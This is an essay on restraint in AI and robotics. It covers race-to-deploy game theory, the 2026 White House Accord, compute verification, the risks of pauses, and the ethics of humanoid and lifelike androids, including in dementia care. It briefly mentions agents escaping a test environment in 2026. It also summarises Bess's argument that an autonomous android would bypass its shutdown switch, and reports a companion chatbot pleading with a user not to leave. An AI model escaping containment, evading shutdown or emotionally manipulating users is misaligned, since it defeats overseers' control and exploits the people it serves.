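Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two countries compete to deploy an AI worth *V* to the winner at a cost of *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe each country suffers damage *D*. When the loser gets no share of the benefits, the payoffs are

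leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The damage term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. The country should therefore deploy whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

Let *V* be 100, *I* be 10, π be 80% and *D* be 1,000. On average, the leader would lose 130 and the follower 200, so each country would rather lead, even at a loss. Tan calls the range of *V* where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and it widens as *D* grows. A planner who cared about both countries would not deploy until *V* exceeded 512.5.

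A country that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to go first. With *D* at 1,000, a five-point advantage in safety is worth 50 units, so the people who fear AI most may have the most reason to race. Tan cites Amodei as an example. Amodei rejects that description, writing that his "Race to the Top" strategy means setting an example that competitors copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

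Tan's result depends on comparing only leading and following. If neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than losing 130. Tan acknowledges that in another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation can be stable when the damage exceeds the advantage of going first. He explains that the countries in that model choose before a race begins, while those in his are already in one. The main difference between the models is therefore whether the race can still be called off.

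Tan proposes two remedies. First, a developer could post a large deposit that it would lose if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the suicide region completely, which Tan concedes nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still help. Second, the winner could promise to share the benefits, though in the example the loser would have to receive almost 49% of them. The United States and China seem unlikely to promise that, and even less likely to believe such a promise from each other.

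### The argument that racing does not pay

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. They start from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival races. They then make two changes.

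First, they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. A race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and a country that feared losing might start a war to stop its rival. AI could also help one side find the other's nuclear weapons, which would weaken the deterrence that has kept either from striking first. Second, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt the winner could dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough, and rivals could shrink it by stealing the model or sabotaging data centres.

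Racing alone now only ties with mutual waiting, so racing is no longer the better choice in every case. But a country whose rival races still gets 1 for racing and 0 for waiting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only the order of the numbers matters, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. Their case therefore relies heavily on the claim that no rival is certain to race.

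In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many companies published their models. That argument is harder to maintain after 2026. In May of that year, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). Trump's remarks do not prove that China is racing, though they may encourage it to start.

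### What governments and companies did

Amodei called for pacing in September, and OpenAI, a competitor, gave the idea some support the next month by listing pacing among its own aims. The White House objected to binding limits. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the end of September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

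China described the call as a Cold War tactic. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. To Beijing, that could look like a plan to slow the race while America is ahead and China cannot buy the equipment to catch up. The charge suggests that China would want looser export controls in return for slowing down, though it doesn't show that a slowdown would be bad for China.

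The United States and China have agreed on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced steps to establish it around a Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed them. A hotline does not limit what anyone may build, but it could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, an error that could lead to war.

In the United States, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI that surpasses people. The Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms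 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes the president comparing the Accord to a constitution.

The September text contained no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

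| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

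All five are voluntary, and the last is only an aim. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible request after the summer's incidents, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also choose and presumably pay them, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing.

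None of the five commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. A company could meet every deadline while training its next model as fast as it can. The Accord is therefore precautionary but does not restrain development, though anyone who later wanted to enforce a limit on the pace of development would need the same auditors and monitoring teams.

### What inspectors could see

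Restraint is easier to agree on when each side can check the other, and computing power is the easiest thing to check. Carlsmith points out that advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that large data centres need a lot of electricity. Inspectors can visit data centres, count chips and perhaps use devices that report where a chip is and what it is doing.

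The MIRI draft shows how such a limit might work. It caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations and leaves 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If each chip carries out about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 together would take about five years to reach the cap. Anyone trying to exceed it quickly would need many more chips, and a large hidden cluster is much easier to find than a small one.

Better algorithms are much harder to observe, because a researcher can develop one in an ordinary office and test it on any chips the inspectors missed. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a leading country paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate's margin of error runs from 5 to 14 months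 per halving, so the rival with a tenth might need anything from 17 months to almost four years. Gan's model allows 12 months before a rival catches up, which at the eight-month rate would fit a rival with about 35% of the leader's computing power.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would not cover most of that year's Claude models.

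A fixed cap on the size of a training run will therefore lose force quickly. If the computation needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. If it halves every five months, the same drop would take less than three years. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. A limit on the total number of chips a company can use for research would therefore also slow the search for better algorithms. Kaplan's statement is a much stronger argument against relying on caps on single training runs than against limiting total computing power.

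Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with an employee's access, can notice changes that counting chips would not reveal, such as a new method that makes training ten times cheaper. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But they see only what happens in companies that admit them, and governments would be reluctant to let a rival's nationals read their best algorithms. Satellites and chip records might reveal a foreign data centre, but nobody would have a dependable way to see what methods a secret state project was using.

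Detecting a violation is also not enough to prevent one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information, from enforcement, which makes cheating less attractive. In the two-country example, if the risk from rushing alone were 40%, a country would gain 6 units by breaking the agreement (60 instead of 54), so a penalty of more than 6 units would leave it worse off for cheating. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Carlsmith mentions the stranger possibility that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down. That would be a powerful deterrent, but one side might attack a data centre by mistake.

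Tan expects verification to help most early on. Countries that can see their rivals are years from succeeding have time to be careful. Near the end, a country that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. An early agreement therefore has a better chance than one attempted in the last months.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that a halt could last for decades. This seems about right if methods keep improving at roughly the present rate. Restraint would then probably hold long enough for proposals that need two or three years, but probably not for those that need decades.

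### How restraint could backfire

An agreement that held might still do harm. Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power. The easiest way to stop a race to build AI is to leave only one developer, such as a single international project or one country strong enough to stop all the others. Whoever controlled that developer would also control the most powerful AI in existence.

Searching for secret research on algorithms would add to the danger. To be highly confident that nobody was doing forbidden research, governments would need extensive surveillance of laboratories, universities and private computers, which Carlsmith finds much scarier than counting chips. A government with authoritarian ambitions could use the same system against its opponents. This is a good reason to accept some minor cheating and plan for a shorter pause rather than pursue a perfect halt.

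His other main worry is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. They might slow down at home while others continued, or share their secrets with an international body whose staff leaked them. He complains that people who work on AI safety have often been unwilling to admit this trade-off. He is probably right, although companies can easily abuse the argument by invoking China against any rule they dislike.

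Restraint could also waste political support. Carlsmith notes that a clumsy rule might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, and that progress could build up during a pause and then reach an unprepared society all at once. OpenAI's pauses were too short for either problem to appear.

### Whether a pause could be undone

Supporters of a halt often say it is safer to err on the side of waiting, because people can always resume later. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people would reverse a halt once AI was safe. Others think a pause would end investment in AI for decades, and Bostrom fears it would become entrenched.

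The dispute greatly affects the calculation. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% chance of turning into a thirty-year one. The expected delay is then 3.9 years (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), so the expected harm to patients is almost four times that of a one-year delay. At the earlier break-even of 0.5 percentage points a year, the pause would have to lower the risk by about two points to be worthwhile, unless safety work continued through the extra years.

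Past restraints have varied in how long they lasted. Biologists ended their halt on recombinant DNA research after seven months. But the American drug law of 1962 is still in force, and an agency created to prevent dangerous AI would have little reason to declare that it was no longer needed. Governments have also permanently abandoned technologies such as nuclear-powered aircraft, though they had much less to gain from these than from AI.

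That difference favours Grace. AI is so valuable to companies and armies that they would press hard for a restart, and the same pressure is the main reason to doubt that a halt would hold. A critic who argues both that a pause would collapse under competition and that it would last for ever needs to explain how both could happen. One answer is that a pause would collapse unless a powerful body enforced it, and that body might then refuse to give up its power, making the pause permanent.

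Investment is a lesser problem. During a halt to frontier training, companies could still sell access to existing models, so they would still have income. Investors would be more likely to leave if nobody could say what would end the halt. A halt with a review date and an end condition that outsiders can check would frighten them less than one that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus", and officials would find it harder to prolong.

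### Who should set the pace

So far the companies that build frontier models have done most of the restraining. Dave Karpf, a political scientist who writes about technology, objects to leading firms setting the pace. His objection is clearly a strong one, because a leading firm gains from any limit that also stops others from overtaking it. Amodei's answer to the general suspicion of such firms is that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Even if that is true, it shows only that one company has sometimes behaved well, and the public cannot vote out its chief executive if it stops.

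Carlsmith describes a better arrangement within one country. A regulator that builds no AI itself would examine each company's evidence of safety before the next dangerous step, keep the company's trade secrets confidential, and let the companies go on competing. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft this way. He thinks companies whose work might kill everyone should have to provide at least as much evidence as an aircraft maker or nuclear plant operator does now, which is hard to dispute.

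Such a regulator would solve much of the problem that Karpf raises, but it would not be neutral between countries. An American agency can judge fairly between OpenAI and Anthropic while its government still wants both of them to stay ahead of China. No existing international body has both the authority to judge between the two countries and the trust of their governments, so for now any limit on their race would have to be one that each government could verify for itself and would still want to keep.

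## Weighing restraint on androids and humanoid robots

A rule about androids might concern their strength, their human appearance, their ability to act independently, or the possibility that they could feel something. A government can limit any one of these without limiting the others. For example, it could cap the force of a robot's arms but still allow a lifelike face. The dangers differ too. A strong robot can break someone's hip and a lifelike one can deceive people, but neither harm would be a catastrophe in the sense used so far. Independent action might lead to a catastrophe, and if an android could feel, the android itself might be the victim.

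### What the robots can do and where they go

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had sorted car parts with 96% success on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or whether it kept up with the line. The number of attempts matters because 48 successes out of 50, for example, would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

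Household tasks are harder. The same AI model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). DeepMind's baseline model failed every attempt at both tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier model, from July, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

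General-purpose language models can also direct humanoids with help. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. Newer models have improved, but still cannot run a humanoid without such a controller.

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of the year, about five times as many as a year earlier. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the average price had fallen to just under $30,000. About 69% of the robots went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government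 data centres, down from 84% a year before. Most of the third-quarter growth came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places, according to 第一财经's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026).

Few of these humanoid robots are androids in the strict sense. The two best-selling makers, Agibot and Unitree, mostly sell robots that nobody would mistake for a person. A ban on lifelike androids would therefore leave most of today's market untouched, but a limit on robots' strength could affect nearly all of it.

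### Strength and the safety record

Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths, most of them involving fixed machines that struck a worker. Factories have traditionally dealt with this danger by putting robots behind fences, but humanoids are meant to work in places without fences.

The best-known humanoid incidents so far are near misses. In February 2025, a Unitree H1 lurched towards spectators at a festival in China. In a video from that spring, another H1 hanging from a small crane thrashed its limbs while two men backed away. The explanation at the time was that its operators had run walking software while its feet were off the ground. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull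 and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

A short record without deaths would be weak evidence that humanoids are safe. Suppose 10,000 humanoids had each worked near people for 1,000 hours and killed nobody. Those 10 million hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate above about one per 3.3 million hours. American construction workers, whose job is dangerous, die at a rate of roughly one per 20 million hours. Regulators would need several times as many hours of operation to show that working beside a humanoid was even that safe.

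A humanoid is also harder to stop safely than a fixed arm. A robot that balances on two legs may fall if someone cuts its power. A 70-kilogram robot that falls from standing releases about as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from five or six metres, so an emergency stop could injure a frail person whom the robot was helping to stand.

Safety standards do not yet fully cover humanoid robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers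 might argue that a robot does not evolve if its training ended before they sold it, which would exempt many humanoids from this assessment. The regulation also requires designers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine, as well as collision risks.

These dangers justify limits on robots' force and speed near people, independent testing, and public reporting of accidents. A moratorium on humanoids would go too far, because injuries happen one at a time and manufacturers can correct a faulty design. But limits on force also reduce the benefits, since any robot that can lift an adult out of bed is strong enough to hurt one.

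### Can a machine be both independent and controlled?

The historian Michael Bess makes a much broader case for restraint in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. He imagines the first android with human-level intelligence and humanlike motives. Like people who exercise or study, it wants to improve itself, so it redesigns its body and software. The improved android then redesigns itself again, better and faster. Within weeks, its designers can no longer recognise or predict it.

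Designers might try to prevent this with a shutdown switch, a built-in morality or rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Bess thinks all of these would fail because a truly autonomous android would find a way to bypass the switch, revise the morality and reinterpret the laws. An android that could not do so would not really be autonomous, and its usefulness would be limited. People must therefore choose between control and autonomy. Since an autonomous machine might threaten humanity's existence, Bess would defer building one indefinitely, until people were "completely certain" that it would do no harm.

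The weak point in Bess's argument is the assumption that a machine has either full autonomy or none. A nurse uses her own judgement for most of a shift but does not prescribe morphine, partly because she agrees with the rule against it. A robot might likewise have wide freedom over how to tidy a room but no freedom to do something else instead. Even an android that could rewrite its values might not want to, just as a loving father would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about his children. Engineers do not yet know how to give a machine values it would reliably keep, but Bess's definition of autonomy does not show that they never will.

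He is also too optimistic in expecting machines that lack autonomy to remain under firm control. The software agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in 2026 were nothing like the artificial persons he describes.

Nobody could be certain that such a machine was harmless, so his deferral amounts to a permanent ban. Fasulo (2020) reaches a milder conclusion from similar fears in *On the Construction of Artificial Moral Agents*. He distinguishes a machine with fixed ethics from one that chooses its own, and would wait before building the second kind. He adds that people have no duty to create such beings unless conscious life would otherwise end, so not building an android does not wrong it.

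The danger Bess describes depends little on the android's body, because software can improve itself without any changes to the body. A ban on autonomous androids would therefore leave most of the danger in place. Restraint on frontier training, if it worked, would address the danger whether or not the system had a body.

More modest limits on independence make sense for robots that exist now. Staff could approve each new kind of task, and a tested controller inside the robot could handle balance and contact. A remote language model is a poor choice for these jobs because, as *Robot-Use Agents* describes, there is a delay between its commands. Regulators should also test whether strangers can talk a robot into doing harm. When DeepMind tried hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, its earlier robot-reasoning model resisted 82% of them and its newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted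 99.5%, 凤凰网 reports. A different model moved the arms in the Mercedes trial, so Argon's score does not show how well that model would resist such requests.

### Faces that pass for human

In *The Aesthetics of Humanoid Robot Design*, the philosopher and psychotherapist Eric Litwack (2025) argues for restraint on androids that are difficult to distinguish from people, though he finds them impressive as well as troubling. He argues that people tend to see minds in things that do not have them, and as androids become more realistic, people will have real doubts about whether they are conscious. People also disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness, so better science alone would not settle who counts as a person. Litwack concludes that lifelike androids would distort emotional, social and moral judgement, and that their clever design does not justify this.

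The AI researcher Joanna Bryson warns that democracy would mean nothing if people could "buy and sell more citizens than there are humans". The roboticist Alan Winfield has a simpler objection, that it is unethical to make a robot look human when it "is not much smarter than a washing machine". Winfield helped write a set of British principles for robotics, including one that designers should not deceive vulnerable users and should make it clear that a robot is a machine.

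Bryson's warning is sound, but it concerns law more than appearance. Androids could outvote people only if a government gave them votes, and it could refuse however human they looked. Winfield's point about ability is weaker now that a lifelike robot connected to a current language model can hold a real conversation. But this fluency makes the other deception worse, because it makes an android more convincing when it seems to care.

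The largest gap in Litwack's case is that people already form such beliefs about machines without faces. Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, describes press reports of a man who attempted murder because he believed OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. He had only exchanged text with it. Lifelike faces may strengthen such beliefs, but stopping their use would not affect the most widespread source, which is machines without faces.

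Litwack proposes an international moratorium on making and distributing these androids, and suggests it last one to two years. This is a pause as defined earlier, because it would end on a set date regardless of what people had learned. He would use the time for public consultation, research and work on new policies. A better plan would name the questions to answer, such as whether users trust a lifelike robot more than its abilities justify, and whether they still do after someone explains how it works.

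The pause would do little harm, because hardly anyone depends on lifelike androids yet. Litwack expects little smuggling, since robots are large and complicated to build. That is plausible for a whole android but not for a silicone face, which an owner could add to an ordinary humanoid after buying the robot. Inspectors would therefore have to check for changes made by owners as well as inspect factory shipments.

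Demand could also rise as androids come to look more human. In *Affirmative Action for Androids*, Licon quotes research by Maya Mathur and David Reichling on the "uncanny valley", the dislike people feel for faces that are almost but not quite human. They found that likeability recovers sharply once faces become even more humanlike. Discomfort therefore discourages sales of today's imperfect androids, but might stop doing so as androids improve.

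### If an android could suffer

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that engineers might otherwise create enormous numbers of suffering beings before anyone knew how to recognise their suffering. He would let new evidence shorten, extend or narrow the moratorium.

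Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that are bad for it, and be unable to distance itself from those states by recognising them as representations. Engineers could therefore prevent suffering by reliably preventing any one of these conditions, even without a complete theory of consciousness.

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that the boundary of such a moratorium is unclear. A rule against AI that might be conscious requires agreement on which systems are certainly not conscious, and people disagree even about existing language models. He would instead avoid creating AI with "valenced" states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. Researchers can rule out colour experiences in sharks without knowing whether sharks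 are conscious, because sharks lack the eye cells needed to tell colours apart. Similarly, they could rule out suffering in an android that had no valenced states.

This rule is more practical, but androids may be a difficult case for it. A robot that works close to people has to detect when it presses too hard or damages its own hand. The simplest design might be an internal state that makes it stop, protect the hand and avoid the same situation in future. Such a state is close to what researchers would look for as a sign of negative valence, though it is not necessarily pain. A strict ban could therefore remove a feature that made strong robots safer. McClelland accepts that his rule might hold back useful AI, but thinks critics should have to show that progress requires valenced states.

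Estimates of the chance that AI can feel anything vary widely. Kaczmarek cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, and that they would exist by 2034 at 25%. She also cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's tentative estimate of a one in a thousand chance that AI with moral standing will exist by 2030. The survey and the estimate concern different properties, since a system might have experiences without being able to suffer.

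Even a small chance that humanoid robots can feel could matter at the scale of mass production. IDC expects manufacturers to ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). If all of them ran similar software, probably either all of them could feel or none could. A 1% chance of feeling would then mean a 1% chance that all of them could, rather than that about 7,500 could, so a mistake would affect the whole fleet at once.

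Precaution on behalf of machines also harms people, and Kaczmarek argues that these harms are more likely in the short term because they have already begun. She describes a user who told the companion chatbot Replika that she had to attend to her crying child. The chatbot replied, "No, please don't go." Comforting a machine takes time away from people who need it. Reports also suggest that some soldiers have been reluctant to send robots to clear mines because they felt sorry for the robots, and a soldier who went instead could be killed.

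Kaczmarek would still avoid some experiments with unclear benefits, such as joining a neural network to a living organism that can feel pain. But she considers it disproportionate to halt language models merely because nobody can rule out that they are self-aware. This seems right for ordinary humanoids too, since researchers can avoid deliberately building pain into a robot without stopping production of robots that sort brackets.

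Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, go further and would presume that AI is not conscious until there is a scientific consensus and a formal legal decision that it is. They fear that operators would otherwise hesitate to shut down a dangerous machine, and that companies would blame their robots for accidents to escape liability. Both are good reasons to keep an off switch and hold manufacturers liable. But scientists may never reach a consensus on consciousness, so the presumption could allow feeling machines to be mistreated indefinitely. Bess's demand for certainty has the same defect, because it also sets a burden of proof that may be impossible to meet.

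Zhou and colleagues, like Kaczmarek, nevertheless oppose cruelty to humanlike robots. Someone who buys an android in order to beat it may reveal or reinforce something bad in his character, and may upset onlookers. Laws could restrict such behaviour for people's sake without granting the robot any rights.

### Persons made to serve

Many people want androids as servants. Epoché Magazine's *Is it Morally Permissible to Create AI Androids Merely to Serve us?* (2024) argues that creating androids for this purpose would be wrong if they were persons, meaning self-aware, rational beings that can make their own choices. It relies on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. Creating a person only to do housework would mean treating that person as a tool.

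A utilitarian might reply that a thousand android servants could free billions of people from drudgery, and that this benefit would outweigh the wrong. The essay answers that people could not predict all the consequences, and that most would reject the same reasoning if androids outnumbered humans and put them to work. More simply, an android that is not a person could do the same chores, so people could have nearly all the benefit without creating a class of servants. The utilitarian argument works only if some important job requires a person and no human is willing to do it.

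The wrong is harder to identify if the android enjoys serving. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defended building robots that want to do people's chores, since they would be doing what they wanted. But the manufacturer would have chosen those wants for its own convenience, and a contented servant who could never have wanted anything else is not obviously free. Licon adds that makers may have special duties to the beings they create, as parents do. He also argues that being made of silicon would not exclude an android from moral concern, because a patient would keep her moral standing if doctors gradually replaced her body and brain with synthetic parts and her memories and personality survived.

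It is doubtful that any of this applies. The Epoché essay itself finds it more plausible that the androids we can now foresee are complex machines that behave as if they were persons. So the argument supports not setting out to build a person as a servant, but it gives almost no reason to stop making cleaning robots.

### What robots have done for people in care

Robots are most clearly useful in dangerous work, such as clearing mines or entering burning buildings, where sending a machine instead of a person may save a life. A human shape can help a robot use stairs and door handles built for people, but a human face doesn't help with this work and may make people less willing to risk the robot.

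Elderly care is the stronger case for humanlike machines. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Japanese roboticist best known for lifelike androids, described their role as "companions", according to The Hastings Center.

The best evidence on robot companions comes from a trial of Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) randomised 28 Australian care facilities, with 415 residents, to three groups. The first group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, the second spent the same time with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, and the third received usual care. In video recordings, residents with Paro showed somewhat more pleasure and less agitation than those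 receiving usual care. Compared with the switched-off seal, Paro only increased engagement, for example by getting residents to talk and look at it more. There was no difference between the groups on a standard agitation questionnaire. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having something soft to hold.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2022) tested Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, in English and Japanese care homes. Residents had the robot for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Their emotional well-being improved compared with that of residents who received usual care, but their loneliness did not fall significantly. Only 33 people completed the trial, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the novelty would wear off.

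The evidence for lifelike androids is weaker. In *Does Elderly Enjoy Playing Bingo with a Robot?* (2021), Mishra, Tulsulkar and colleagues studied bingo games in a nursing home, some of them hosted by Nadine, an android with a realistic face. They filmed the games and used software to judge the players' emotions and involvement, which seemed better when Nadine was there. But they did not compare Nadine with a plainly mechanical robot, so the study cannot show whether the realistic face helped.

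Robots can also make work for staff. According to *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, a forum post quoting the journalist Samuel Greengard, workers in Japanese care facilities had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and typically stopped using them within days. The anthropologist James Wright described similar problems in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), after observing a lifting machine, Paro and Pepper in a nursing home. However, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), which used data from 860 Japanese nursing homes, found that homes with robots employed more care workers on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. These robots mostly helped with tasks such as lifting and monitoring, so the finding supports the use of such machines more than the use of lifelike robots.

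### A lifelike android for people with dementia

Suppose a company offers care homes an android with a realistic face and a warm voice. In the evenings, when few staff are on duty, it would sit with residents with dementia, many of whom become agitated at that time. It could also help them out of chairs.

The home should leave the lifting to staff and hoists for now. If the android made 40 transfers a day and succeeded at the Mercedes rate of 96%, it would fail more than once a day. These failures would matter more than dropped brackets because a dropped resident may break a hip. The android should do only a few approved tasks and call a person when someone is in distress. Its makers should give it no pain-like states, which it does not need for conversation, and should not train it to plead for company as Replika did. Residents would still get the companionship the company is offering.

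The case for allowing the remaining feature, a human face, is that a resident with advanced dementia may find it comforting, and that carers already use comforting fictions. They give some residents dolls, which a few take for real babies. In a 2006 survey of 112 staff in British care settings by Ian James and colleagues, nearly all said they had lied to residents. If a widow asks every evening when her husband is coming home, telling her he is dead may only make her grieve again.

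A human carer who lies to a widow can watch her face and change course, and is still a real person sitting with her. An android would give her a false belief about the relationship itself. The care home might also use the android as a reason to schedule fewer staff, and she could not complain that nobody had visited. For a lonely person this is the most serious danger, since it could turn a small benefit into a large loss.

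Telling residents that the android is a machine will not solve the problem, because many will forget within minutes. The EU's AI Act requires companies to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. But a resident may not recognize what is obvious to her visiting daughter. A recital to the Act calls for taking age and disability into account when the system is meant for vulnerable people, so regulators have grounds to ask for more than a posted notice.

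A rule against passing as human would therefore have to govern the design. The android could have a visibly mechanical neck and hands, or a simplified face. Ishiguro's Telenoid is one such design. It has a bald head, minimal features and short stubs for arms, and a human operator speaks through it. Researchers have tried it with older people who have dementia. No design will prevent every misunderstanding, since some residents believe that dolls are alive, but designers can avoid encouraging the mistake.

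| Option | What residents would lose | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all care androids | Any benefit from robot companions of human shape | Deception and injury by androids | Gives up possible benefits without learning whether they are real |
| Rule against passing as human | Any extra comfort from a lifelike face | Most deliberate deception | Some residents will still be confused |
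| Supervised trials of lifelike faces | Wider access until the results arrive | Large-scale harm from an untested design | Exposes some residents to possible deception |

A simple calculation shows what a trial could be worth. Suppose a lifelike face has a 40% chance of comforting residents overall, which would add 2 units of well-being per resident per year compared with a mechanical face on the same robot, and a 60% chance of distressing them, which would take away 3. Giving the lifelike version to 10,000 residents at once would bring an expected loss of 1 unit per resident per year (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3). A ban on lifelike faces would bring neither gain nor loss, because the residents would keep the mechanical version.

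If a two-year trial showed which was true, the homes could adopt the lifelike face only if it helped. Over ten years the expected gain would be 0.4 × 2 × 8 × 10,000, or 64,000 units. The about 180 residents given the lifelike version in the trial would face an expected loss of at most 360 units. With these values, adopting the face at once would be better than a trial only if the chance that it helped were above about 88%, and the evidence so far does not justify that much confidence.

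Delay matters to these residents, many of whom will live only another two or three years. But they would lose just the possible advantage of a realistic face, since they could still have a mechanical companion, a robot seal or, preferably, a visitor. Similarly, American patients who waited for thalidomide had other sedatives.

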